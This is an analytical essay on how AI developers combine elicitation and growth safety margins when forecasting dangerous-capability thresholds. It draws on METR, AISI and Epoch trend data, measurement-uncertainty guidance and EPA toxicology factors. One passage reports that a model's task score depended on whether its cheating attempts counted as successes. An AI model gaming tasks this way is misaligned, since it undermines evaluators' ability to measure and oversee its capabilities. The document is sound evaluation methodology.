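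Scaffolding has probably contributed little to METR's recent slope, which fits METR's finding that commercial coding agents did no better than its own scaffolds. Post-training has probably contributed much more. *How to game the METR plot* argues that AI companies focus on the kinds of tasks METR uses, such as cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering, and that OpenAI has been explicit about targeting these in its Codex models. The suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon considerably. If the argument is right, an evaluator who adds a fine-tuning allowance to METR's slope counts fine-tuning twice. The evaluator should also hesitate to use the slope for biology, where developers may have trained their models less intensively.

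The choice of starting date matters more than any of this. Time Horizon 1.1 gives a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. Over six months, these correspond to growth by factors of 1.9, 2.6 and 4.2. The older suite gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. All these figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

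METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Only 31 of the tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those. Estimates below 16 hours can also be very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. This was twice the estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier, and Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration is real or a statistical artifact. An evaluator who fits a line through the last few points may therefore be extrapolating noise. The 24 hours in the running example are also above the 16-hour limit, so a later test on the same suite could not confirm them.

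METR published a larger update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week. At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 3.2 in six months, which happens to match the growth margin in the running example. Before applying this factor to a score from the older suite, an evaluator should find out which earlier models METR reran on the new tasks.

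### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber horizons

AISI does almost the opposite of METR. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives each model a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task, so that results stay comparable over time. AISI says this understates what the models can do. It doesn't say whether it reran older models, but rerunning them matters less when the setup stays the same.

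In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend.

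A growth trend measured with a fixed setup includes gains from new models and their post-training, but not from better scaffolds or larger token budgets. An evaluator can therefore add a separate factor for those gains. Multiplying the trend by this factor may still give too small a margin, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do. In AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, which allow up to 100 million tokens, performance would probably have kept improving beyond the limit, especially for recent models.

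Suppose a larger budget lengthens an older model's horizon by a factor of 1.2 and lengthens the horizon of a model released six months later by a factor of 1.8 (both numbers are invented). If the capped trend shows growth by a factor of 2.4 over those six months, growth with the larger budget for both models is 2.4 × 1.8 ÷ 1.2, or 3.6. The share of the larger-budget horizon elicited under the cap has fallen by a third.

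The simple scaffold may have the opposite effect. AISI's broader report on trends found that, on software problems, the gap between a simple scaffold and the best agent was widest in late 2024 and has since narrowed. If the same happened in cybersecurity, the narrowing gap was raising the share while the cap lowered it. I lean towards a falling share, given how strongly AISI describes the cap's effect, but AISI has published no figure for the net effect.

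AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's data, at the same success rate and for roughly the same period, and got 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview. METR adapts its scaffolds and AISI doesn't, but the two organisations also use different tasks and somewhat different models, so the gap between 4.7 and 4.2 months can't isolate the effect of better elicitation.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

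Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has no scaffold of its own, so how much of its slope comes from better elicitation depends on who ran each benchmark, which scaffold they used, and whether anyone later retested the older models. An evaluator who can't find this out for the benchmarks that matter most should assume that the slope includes some improvement in elicitation and not add a separate factor for later techniques.

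To use the index for a growth margin, evaluators must also convert it into hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five index points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon in METR's sample of models. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score was growing by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the 80% horizon would double about 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months.

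The result is very close to the 4.2 months that AISI found in METR's data, but the match is weak confirmation. The five-point rule comes from METR's horizons, so the converted figure reflects METR's elicitation and much of METR's slope.

The table collects the doubling times. The six-month factors are calculated from them.

| Series | Doubling time | Six-month factor | Elicitation along the trend |
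|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.9 | Adapted to each model; oldest models not rerun |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 | Adapted to each model; some rerun |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 4.2 | Adapted to each model; some rerun |
| METR's November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 3.2 | Check which models METR reran |
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 1.7 | Simple scaffold, limited tokens |
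| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 2.4 | Simple scaffold, 2.5 million tokens |
| Epoch's index, converted with the rule in Naam | 4.3 months | 2.6 | Differs between benchmarks |

The factors range from 1.7 to 4.2. An evaluator who picks METR's 89 days "because scaffolds are improving so fast" can't use the same reason to justify a separate allowance.

### When progress speeds up

A past slope can also be out of date. From August to October 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic to study how much AI speeds up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's index of benchmark results since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in computation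 was not the cause.

If a developer's time horizon had been doubling every four months and then sped up by the same factor, it would double every 2.1 months and grow 7.2-fold in six months. The interval gives growth of 4.8-fold to 18-fold. A surplus factor of 1.6 is poor insurance against this acceleration because it is unrelated to it and the wrong size. Evaluators who expect faster progress should raise the growth factor itself and give their evidence.

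Evaluators can also count the acceleration in AI progress twice. A trend fitted only to models released since October 2025 already reflects it, so adding a multiplier for "AI now speeds up research" would count it again. The trend also already includes gains from scaffolds and fine-tuning methods that AI systems helped develop, if evaluators tested the models with them.

The 1.9 may not carry over to other developers. METR noted that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

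Naam's larger complaint is that benchmark scores rise faster than performance on real work. By Naam's adjusted figures, AI models succeed 80% of the time on internal research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, while a conversion from Epoch's index predicts success on tasks 33 times as long. METR's November update gives similar evidence for work that needs judgment. METR researchers found none of the test designs that models produced for them useful. A threshold that concerns research in practice may therefore need a slower growth rate than METR's main trend. The factor of 33 doesn't belong in an elicitation margin, though, because it compares two kinds of task and nobody has shown that better elicitation would change it.

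### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Some forecasters estimate how fast training compute is growing and algorithms are improving, combine the two into effective compute, and convert the result into capability. The resulting estimate of how much successor models will gain excludes gains from better elicitation only if the estimate of algorithmic progress leaves out improvements made after the main training run.

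The studies and definitions already discussed differ on this. The entries on post-training are inferences from what each one measures.

| Estimate | What it measures | Does it include post-training? |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Improvement in image-recognition models from algorithms, computation and data | No prompts or scaffolds |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Gains from better training methods, 2012–2023 | No prompts or scaffolds |
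| Davidson and colleagues | Gains from techniques applied to a trained model, expressed as training compute | Nothing else |
| Effective compute in Anthropic's 2023 policy | Pretraining and fine-tuning techniques | Fine-tuning, but not scaffolds |
| Effective compute in Anthropic's version 2.2 | Performance before fine-tuning | No |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark results | Scores of models on benchmarks | Yes, if the models have had it |

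The post-training gains that Davidson and colleagues reported can be added to an estimate of the gains from better pretraining, since the two don't overlap. Adding them to the trend in a benchmark index would count post-training twice, because the index already reflects it.

Even an estimate of growth that excludes post-training can end up including its effects when it is converted into hours. Suppose effective compute, measured before fine-tuning, grows 9x a year, and time horizons have grown 8x a year. A forecaster divides log 8 by log 9 and concludes that each doubling of effective compute corresponds to about 0.95 doublings of the horizon. Effective compute grows 3x in six months, so the forecaster predicts that the horizon will grow by a factor of 3^0.95, or about 2.83.

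That is the whole trend again, because fine-tuning and scaffolds also improved over those years and the conversion credits their effects to effective compute. If later techniques contributed a factor of 1.6 every six months, the proper exponent would be about 0.52, which gives a growth factor of 1.77. To estimate such an exponent, the forecaster needs models that differ in training compute but went through the same post-training and ran in equally good scaffolds. Models of different sizes from one family may come close. An exponent fitted to the history of the best models would count later techniques twice if the evaluator also adds them separately.

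### Choosing the whole trend or separate parts

An evaluator can use either of two growth margins, but has to use one of them throughout:

- *The whole trend.* The growth factor comes from a series whose evaluators kept their elicitation up to date. It includes later techniques and successor gains. The elicitation margin covers only the present shortfall, adjusted if the share is changing.
- *Separate parts.* The successor factor comes from comparing old and new models under the same elicitation, preferably the best available. The factor for later techniques comes from retests of a fixed model. The evaluator multiplies the two.

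With a four-month doubling time, the growth margin over six months should be about 2.83, whether taken directly from the whole trend or calculated by multiplying the factor for later techniques (1.6) by the successor factor (1.77). Multiplying the whole trend by the factor for later techniques gives 4.53, which is always wrong because it counts those techniques twice. Using the successor factor alone, because "the trend covers scaffolding", gives 1.77, which is dangerous because it makes the margin too small.

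For a decision about the newest systems, using the whole trend is usually better because it needs fewer estimates and doesn't require knowing how much of past progress came from scaffolds. The parts need to be estimated separately when the available series used a fixed setup, as AISI's does.

If no one knows how elicitation was handled in a series, either 2.83 or 4.53 could be correct. The evaluator should report both and retest an old model to choose between them, rather than pick a figure in between.

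Some decisions require splitting the growth margin into separate parts, however good the trend is. For example, a decision that covers only model A leaves out the successor factor. A developer also needs separate parts if it plans to do something different from what it did in the past. Suppose it restricts its next training run so that the successor brings half the usual number of doublings. The successor factor falls from 1.77 to 1.33, but outsiders keep writing scaffolds at the old pace, so the growth margin is 1.33 × 1.6, or about 2.1. Halving the doublings in the whole trend would give 1.7, but that assumes outsiders had slowed down too.

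## Combining the margins without adding the same uncertainty again

So far every factor in the running example has been a single number, and the total of 4.8 has been a best guess. A developer that wants to be fairly sure of staying below a threshold also needs to know how far above 4.8 the truth might lie. Once the factors have ranges, a combined margin can be too large for three separate reasons:

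- *Counting an expected gain twice.* Both margins include the likely gain from later techniques, so the best guess is 1.6 times too high.
- *Counting a spread twice.* Both margins include the doubt about how large that gain will be, so the range around the best guess is too wide.
- *Multiplying worst cases.* The evaluator takes a pessimistic figure for every source and multiplies them, although the sources are unlikely to turn out that badly all at once.

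Worst cases can be multiplied by mistake even when the margins don't overlap, so a clean source table does not prevent it.

### Independent sources on a log scale

Measurement scientists have a standard way to combine uncertainties, set out in a guide usually called the GUM. International measurement and standards bodies jointly run the committee behind it, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The guide's main part, *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2008), points out that taking logarithms turns a product of factors into an exact sum. Spreads are easy to combine in a sum.

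Each source needs a median, which the true factor is equally likely to be above or below, and a *log standard deviation*, which is the standard deviation of the factor's natural logarithm. If the log standard deviation is 0.20, the true factor has about a two-thirds chance of being between the median divided by 1.22 (e^0.20) and the median multiplied by 1.22. The spreads below are invented, like the factors.

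| Source | Median factor | Log standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused techniques | 1.5 | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| Later techniques | 1.6 | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| Successor gains | 2.0 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

If the sources are independent, the evaluator multiplies the medians, then squares the log standard deviations, adds them and takes the square root:

Combined log standard deviation = √(0.20² + 0.30² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.44

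In a normal distribution, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so

95th-percentile factor = 4.8 × e^(1.645 × 0.44) ≈ 9.9

The combined spread of 0.44 is much smaller than the sum of the three spreads, 0.75, because a bad surprise from one source often coincides with an ordinary or good result from another.

Teams rarely report log standard deviations, but an evaluator can calculate them from a range. If the range is a 95% interval, the evaluator takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of its top to its bottom and divides by 3.92. For example, METR's agent work on GPT-4 was worth a factor between 1.0 and about 2.0, which gives a log standard deviation of about 0.18. If a team can give only outer limits and has no reason to think any value between them is more likely than another, the divisor is 3.46. The starting guess of 1.0 to 1.3 for swapping one coding scaffold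 for another then gives a median of 1.14 and a log standard deviation of 0.08.

The evaluator can't combine margins without double counting if a team supplies only a single "safe" figure. JCGM warns that putting the largest conceivable error into the formula produces a result with no clear meaning, which nobody can use in a later calculation. The evaluator should ask the team for a best guess and a spread, and add the safety margin only at the end.

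The formula assumes that each factor's logarithm is roughly normal. When it isn't, perhaps because a gain is probably small but might be enormous, a computer can draw a random value for each source, multiply the values, and repeat this many thousands of times. The evaluator then uses the 95th percentile of the results. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the current introduction to the GUM, lists this as one of two principal methods. This method also makes a double count easier to find, because the program will contain the same variable in two places.

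### Four answers from the same estimates

The table compares the correct calculation with three mistaken ones. All four start from the same medians and spreads. If those estimates are right, the last column gives the chance that the true factor is higher than the calculated one.

| Calculation | Factor | Horizon from a 5-hour score | Chance of a higher true factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source once | 9.9 | 49 hours | 1 in 20 |
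| Each source's own 95th percentile, multiplied | 16.5 | 82 hours | about 1 in 400 |
| Two overlapping margins, treated as independent | 18.4 | 92 hours | about 1 in 900 |
| The two margins' 95th percentiles, multiplied | 26.4 | 132 hours | about 1 in 20,000 |

The very small chances depend on the tails of the distribution, where nobody has evidence, so they show only the rough size of the error. An evaluator who believes that 132 hours is a 95% figure is using a far more cautious estimate than they realize.

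The bottom row contains all three faults. Counting the expected gain from later techniques twice multiplies the correct 9.9 by 1.6. Counting their spread twice, as though the second copy were an independent source, multiplies the result by about 1.17, and multiplying the two 95th percentiles raises it by another factor of about 1.43. Together, these faults make the result about 2.7 times too large.

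A reviewer can also correct the margin's median but not its spread. Suppose the reviewer divides the growth margin's median by 1.6, to get 2.0, but leaves its log standard deviation at 0.39, which still includes the uncertainty about later techniques. The best guess is then correct at 4.8, but the 95th percentile is 11.5 instead of 9.9. Subtracting the variance from later techniques as well (0.39² − 0.30² ≈ 0.25²) leaves a log standard deviation of about 0.25, which is the successor's own spread.

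Even without the double count, the correct calculation gives about 49 hours, well above the 30-hour threshold. The earlier figure of 24 hours was below the threshold, but it was a best guess, and the same estimates imply a chance of about 31% that the successor will exceed 30 hours. The developer could continue under a policy based on the best guess, but not under a policy requiring 95% confidence, with or without the double count. Under the stricter policy, the worst of the four calculations changes the decision only for thresholds between 49 and 132 hours.

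### Why a correlation does not repair the overlap

Later techniques are in both the elicitation margin and the growth margin, so the two margins are correlated. If the next six months bring better scaffolds than anyone expected, both will turn out too small together. Their log standard deviations are 0.36 and 0.39, and their correlation is the shared squared spread divided by the product of the two:

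0.30² / (0.36 × 0.39) ≈ 0.64

Treating the margins as independent does not remove the overlap. It lowers the result from 26.4 to 18.4, but the median is still 7.68 because independence affects only the spread. In effect, the analyst has assumed that two unrelated sets of later techniques will appear, each worth about 1.6.

Using the true correlation makes the result worse. It raises the 95th percentile to about 23.5, because the two copies of the same gain rise and fall together. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a successor that benefits twice from every later technique.

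JCGM gives an example in which uncertainties should be combined using their correlation. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. A formula for independent errors gives a total uncertainty of 0.32 ohms, but the correct answer is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard is added ten times, once for each resistor.

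There really are ten resistors in the row, so the shared error belongs in the total ten times. Later techniques will improve the successor only once. The margins overlap because two teams described the same event, and no correlation can turn two descriptions into one event. The evaluator has to change the formula itself:

log(total) = log(elicitation margin) + log(growth margin) − log(later techniques)

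With the correct correlations, this reproduces the median of 4.8 and the 95th percentile of 9.9. Giving later techniques their own row from the start is simpler. JCGM recommends the same approach when one thermometer supplies the temperature corrections for two quantities. The analyst enters the two uncorrected quantities and makes the thermometer's calibration a separate input, which removes the correlation.

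If the two teams give different estimates for later techniques, say 1.4 and 1.8, the evaluator has two estimates of the same factor. The evaluator can average them or ask the teams to agree on one, but should not multiply them.

Some correlations remain after every source has its own row. For example, AI systems that speed up research may bring better scaffolds and a stronger successor in the same months. If later techniques and successor gains had a correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile would rise from 9.9 to about 11.2, or 56 hours. Leaving this correlation out makes the margin too small, and JCGM warns that ignoring such dependencies can lead to wrong decisions when a result is compared with a limit. If all three sources were perfectly correlated, the figure would be 16.5, the same as multiplying their 95th percentiles. Multiplying worst cases is therefore correct only in that extreme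 situation, and an evaluator who does it should have evidence that the sources are that strongly correlated.

### The measurement guide's rule on double counting

The GUM separates uncertainty found by statistical analysis of repeated observations (Type A) from uncertainty judged from other information, such as specifications or experience (Type B). In clause 4.3.10, it tells analysts not to "double-count" uncertainty components. The Type A analysis already includes whatever part of an effect contributed to the scatter of the observations, so analysts should add a Type B estimate only for the rest of that effect.

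The words "to the extent" matter in AI evaluation because overlaps are often partial. Suppose evaluators run a test many times and switch between three ways of wording the instructions. The scatter in the scores already includes the variation caused by switching between those three wordings. If an expert adds an allowance for "sensitivity to prompts", it should cover only wordings unlike the three.

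The example has ignored uncertainty in the measured score itself. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 0.39. If the 5-hour score were equally uncertain and none of the margins already covered this, the evaluator would add it as a fourth component, which would raise the 95th percentile from 49 hours to about 63.

But METR's fivefold projection for that model had already allowed for this uncertainty. A cautious reader who multiplied the top of the interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, by the same five would get about 29 hours. That is above the 20 hours that METR judged too short for the catastrophic risks under study, so counting the uncertainty twice would have cast doubt on a conclusion that the evidence supported.

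But clause 4.3.10 covers only the spread. The GUM calls for a correction when a known effect shifts a result in one direction, and JCGM discourages analysts from enlarging the uncertainty instead of applying the correction. In those terms, the 1.6 for later techniques is a correction and the 0.30 is the uncertainty of that correction, so counting the 1.6 twice means correcting the same result twice. Laboratories don't need a special clause to forbid this because one person usually writes out the whole calculation, but in AI evaluation the two corrections may come from different teams.

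The guide also has a different purpose, stating that evaluating an uncertainty "should not be confused with assigning a safety limit". It recommends realistic uncertainties instead of deliberately large ones, partly because an analyst normally can't tell which direction of error is safe. Someone comparing a model with a danger threshold usually can, which weakens the guide's argument against caution but not its advice about when to add it. JCGM allows users of a result to multiply the uncertainty by a factor that suits their needs, provided that they estimate the uncertainty realistically first, state the factor, and apply it at the end so that others can easily undo it.

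A third difference is that a metrologist measures an existing object, while a forecaster guesses at a model that nobody has trained. This does not rule out the comparison, because the guide accepts informed judgment as a source of uncertainty estimates. It also shows that statistical estimates can be weaker than judgment. With ten observations, for example, the calculated standard deviation is itself uncertain by 24%. The method can therefore handle the 0.25 for the successor, although using the method does not make that number a good estimate.

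### Overlapping factors in chemical risk assessment

Toxicologists have combined safety factors for decades. To set a *reference dose*, the amount of a chemical that people can probably take in every day without appreciable risk, they divide a dose from a study, often on animals, by several uncertainty factors, each generally 10. The factors allow for differences between people, differences between animals and people, studies shorter than a lifetime, studies in which even the lowest dose did harm, and missing studies.

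A technical panel at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed this method in 2002 and acknowledged that the individual factors overlap. Five factors of 10 would divide the dose by 100,000, which the panel called inappropriate. It recommended limiting the total factor to 3,000 and setting no reference dose where four or more areas would need the full factor of 10. The Federal Emergency Management Agency gives the same upper limit in its description of EPA's practice.

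The panel set the limit partly because of overlap and partly because it thought a chemical with the greatest uncertainty in all five areas probably had too little data behind it to support any number. The same reasoning applies well to AI. If a realistic combined margin is so wide that almost any score could be consistent with almost any capability, the developer should get better evidence before making the comparison.

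The limit itself doesn't transfer well to AI margins. It reduces 100,000 to 3,000 without identifying which uncertainty the factors counted twice, so nobody can tell whether it removes too much or too little. A cap of 5 on AI margins would happen to fix the running example, because it would reduce 7.68 to nearly the correct 4.8. In a period of rapid progress, the same cap would remove margin needed to cover real growth.

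A more useful precedent is EPA's treatment of two safety factors that accounted for nearly the same uncertainty. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires an additional factor of 10 in pesticide limits to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different factor would be safe for them. One reason given in the act is incomplete data. But toxicologists already had a factor for missing studies, often 3 if an assessment lacked either a prenatal study or a two-generation reproduction study, and possibly 10 if it lacked both. An assessor who applied both factors of 10 because of the same two missing studies would have counted the missing data twice and divided the dose by 100.

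The EPA panel concluded that the traditional factors, properly applied, would be adequate for these concerns in most cases. The agency's pesticide office reserved the children's factor for concerns that remained, such as doubts about exposure or serious concern about a sensitivity observed in the young. Under EPA guidance on the children's factor, assessors ask whether the uncertainty factors already in the assessment are enough. This is close to the rule of one margin per source of uncertainty, with the additional factor covering only what the others don't.

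Chemical factors differ from AI margins in other ways. The factor of 10 for differences between animals and people combines an expected difference with uncertainty about its size, so an assessor can't remove the expected part and keep only the uncertainty. Chemical factors are also mostly defaults that assessors apply to many chemicals, while a growth margin concerns one developer over a few months. They have no end date, because people's sensitivity to a chemical doesn't increase the way a model's capabilities can when better techniques are published.

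Toxicologists can at least check some defaults against a large number of chemicals. Studies in the 2002 review found that the lowest harmful dose was often about three times the highest harmless one, and occasionally ten times. But according to the US National Academies, the accuracy of the factors is largely unknown, and toxicologists generally can't quantify the uncertainty in a given reference dose. The 2002 panel recommended looking further at methods that use whole distributions. *Bayesian methods for uncertainty factor application for derivation of reference values* reports that a 2014 review by the National Research Council made a similar suggestion. An evaluator who multiplied round numbers would be copying an older practice that toxicologists have been trying to improve.

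### Whether to leave an overlap in place

A double count errs on the safe side, and there are serious arguments for leaving it alone.

**Missing a dangerous model is worse than delaying a harmless one.** A calculation can include this difference directly. Suppose that safeguards would prevent the harm, and that failing to install them in time would be M times as bad as installing them unnecessarily. Installing them is then better on average when the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1 / (1 + M). With M = 19, that is 5%, which amounts to using the 95th percentile. In the running example, the chance is 31%, so a developer should install safeguards if it considers a missed crossing more than about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard.

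How much worse one kind of mistake is than the other therefore determines which percentile to use. An evaluator who moves from the best guess to the 95th percentile because one mistake is worse, and then keeps the overlap between the margins for the same reason, has counted that difference twice.

**No list of sources is certain to be complete**, because evaluators can't add a row to the table for an uncertainty they haven't recognised. JCGM notes that a small stated uncertainty in laboratory work doesn't guarantee a small error, since the analyst may have overlooked an effect entirely. A surplus of any kind gives some protection against such oversights.

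**The log standard deviations in the example could easily be wrong.** If all three were 24% too small, an error one might expect with ten observations, the correct 95th percentile would be about 59 hours instead of 49. Evaluators have fewer than ten observations of successor gains, so the error there could be larger.

Both are good arguments for more margin, and the estimates' weakness is also a reason to widen the spreads. But neither is a reason to set the extra amount equal to the gain from later techniques. Fast-moving techniques may warrant a larger surplus because they are less predictable, but the amount added by double counting depends mainly on the size of the gain. A gain of 2.5 that everyone expects therefore adds more hidden caution than a gain of 1.1 that nobody can predict.

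The surplus caution hidden in the overlap also depends on the kind of decision. Publishing the current model's weights is the least reversible decision a developer makes about a model, but it needs no growth margin, so nothing overlaps and the surplus is zero. When the developer keeps a successor on its own servers, where it can still delete the weights, the surplus is the full 60%.

Hidden caution is also hard to review because nobody chose the surplus, so nobody can explain why it should be 1.6 or what would justify changing it. Toxicology has the same problem. In slides on the reference dose, Chiu (2020) describes factors that everyone assumes to be conservative, "but unclear by how much". Assessments with more factors are more conservative, so people may be protected to very different degrees from two chemicals with the same official margin. Similarly, two AI developers could report the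 same 95% confidence when only one of them had counted later techniques twice.

Another argument for the overlap, which people are less likely to make in public, is that nobody can negotiate away a margin they don't know about. A safety team under pressure to approve a release may prefer protection that never comes up for discussion. But the extra margin will disappear when a new forecaster changes the trend or a reviewer checks the arithmetic, possibly just before an important decision.

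### An explicit reserve and how it erodes

A *reserve* is a separate, stated allowance for uncertainty that none of the listed sources covers. The evaluator combines the listed sources realistically, chooses a percentile that fits the consequences of being wrong, and then multiplies the result by the reserve. With an illustrative reserve of 1.3, the 49 hours in the example become about 64.

The reserve needs a description of what it leaves out, or it will start to duplicate the source table. EPA once had a *modifying factor* for scientific uncertainties that the other factors did not explicitly cover. An EPA panel found only seven cases in the agency's database where assessors had used it, and in all seven their reasons appeared to fit under one of the other factors. The panel recommended dropping it. An AI evaluator should likewise refuse a reserve justified by "scaffolds might improve"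 or "an unknown kind of tool might become available", since later techniques already have a row in the source table. An acceptable reason would be that past totals, even with all their stated ranges, have been too low more often than they should have been. Even then, the evaluator must not use the same past errors both to widen the spreads and to justify the reserve.

The main weakness of a reserve is that people can bargain it down. If a policy is based on the best guess, a reserve of 1.3 turns the 24 hours into 31.2 and the developer has to act. A reserve of 1.2 gives 28.8, and the developer doesn't. Everyone involved in setting the reserve can do this calculation, and no measurement shows that 1.3 is right and 1.2 is wrong.

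An explicit margin may often go unapplied even when a law backs it, as the children's factor for pesticides shows. Naidenko (2020), in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children’s health safety factor*, reviewed 59 EPA risk assessments from 2011 to 2019. Excluding organophosphates, a group of insecticides that EPA handled separately, the agency had applied an additional factor for 4 of the 31 pesticides assessed for short-term exposure through food and 5 of the 41 assessed for long-term exposure. An earlier government audit cited by Naidenko found that EPA applied the full factor of 10 in 22% of decisions between 1996 and 2012.

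The case of the fungicide tebuconazole looks most like bargaining. EPA scientists recommended a factor of 10 in 1998. In 2008 the agency assigned a factor of 3, citing an unpublished analysis, and it kept that factor in 2018. Naidenko considers the animal evidence serious enough to warrant the factor of 10.

These figures don't prove that EPA reduced the margin improperly. Naidenko works for the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation that wants stricter limits, and in many of the cases where the factor is missing, EPA may have correctly removed an overlap, as the 2002 panel intended. In most of the cases where EPA did apply the children's factor to food, its reason was that the study had found no harmless dose, which is also on the traditional list. An outsider can't tell from the totals alone whether EPA removed a duplicate or gave up protection. An AI developer that reduces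 a reserve will face the same suspicion unless it publishes its reasons.

A few rules would make the bargaining harder. The developer can set the reserve before anyone has seen the score and can tell which value would give a convenient answer. It can require approval from someone who isn't responsible for the release date. It can also adopt the pesticide law's default, which keeps the margin unless reliable data justify a change, and add a requirement to publish the data. If a team argues for a smaller reserve because it now understands a particular source of uncertainty, that source should get its own row, with a factor and a spread, so that the team moves the allowance there instead of removing it. Determined managers could still lower the reserve, but a board or regulator could see that it went from 1.3 to 1.2 and ask who changed it.

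Sometimes a reviewer finds the overlap a few days before a decision, too late to settle on a proper reserve. Removing the surplus immediately and releasing the model based on the corrected arithmetic would be reckless. The developer can instead count later techniques once and enter the surplus factor of 1.6 as a temporary reserve with an expiry date. The total best guess stays at 38.4 hours for now, but it is clear that the estimates support only 24 of those hours and that the other 14.4 are a precaution.

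## Recording, retesting and reviewing the margins

The people who rely on a safety margin often didn't calculate it. A board member who reads only "38.4 hours" can't tell whether that figure allows for later techniques once or twice. An evaluation report therefore has to give enough detail for someone else to redo the calculation.

### A report entry that others can recompute

The table shows such an entry for the running example, with invented dates and test conditions.

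| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Train model B and keep its weights on the developer's own servers until 30 April. Threshold: 30 hours, compared with the best guess |
| Score | Model A, tested 31 October: 5 hours at 50% success (95% interval 2.3 to 10.7) |
| Elicitation behind the score | One simple scaffold with a command line and Python; no extra fine-tuning; 8 million tokens per attempt, with no gain after 5 million; refusals fixed and rerun; cheating counted as failure |
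| Unused techniques | 1.5 (log standard deviation 0.20). Techniques available on 31 October. Elicitation margin |
| Later techniques | 1.6 (0.30). Techniques that appear between 1 November and 30 April. Growth margin |
| Successor gains | 2.0 (0.25). B compared with A, both with the techniques of 30 April. Growth margin |
| Combination | Factors multiplied; all uncertainties, including the score's, treated as independent |
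| Reserve | None |
| Result | Best guess 24 hours; 95th percentile 63 hours |

The scoring rule for cheating can change a result by more than all the margins combined. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure, but the two results differ by a factor of about 24, while the whole margin in the example is a factor of 4.8. If evaluators count cheating attempts as successes, the elicitation margin shouldn't also allow for what the model might have achieved honestly in those attempts.

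Each factor needs a start date and an end date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March, but METR published it on 19 May. If a six-month allowance for later techniques started on the publication date, it would miss about two months of new techniques.

A forecast should also be defined so that it can be wrong. In its review of GPT-5, METR considered "incremental development", meaning further gains no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. A successor that improved by more would have fallen outside the forecast instead of proving it wrong. METR later noted this circularity and said it would define forecasts by inputs such as calendar time or computation. The successor row should likewise name a model or a training budget and give the expected gain as the prediction.

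### Setting one source to zero

A reviewer of this entry can go further than the earlier 10% check and assume that one source adds nothing, which means setting its factor to 1 if it is a multiplier. The total should then fall by that source's original factor exactly once.

| Source set to zero | Correct total of 24 hours becomes | Falls by a factor of | Stacked total of 38.4 hours becomes | Falls by a factor of |
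|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused techniques (1.5) | 16 | 1.5 | 25.6 | 1.5 |
| Later techniques (1.6) | 15 | 1.6 | 15 | 2.56 |
| Successor gains (2.0) | 12 | 2.0 | 19.2 | 2.0 |

Without later techniques, the stacked elicitation margin drops from 2.4 to 1.5 and the growth margin from 3.2 to 2.0. Each falls by a factor of 1.6, so the total falls by a factor of 1.6², or 2.56.

The reviewer can also detect partial overlaps by dividing the logarithm of the fall in the total by the logarithm of the factor removed. The result is the number of times the total contains the source. If removing a factor of 1.6 makes the total fall by a factor of 2.02, the total contains later techniques about one and a half times. This could happen if the forecasters used a trend from evaluators who had updated only some of their scaffolds.

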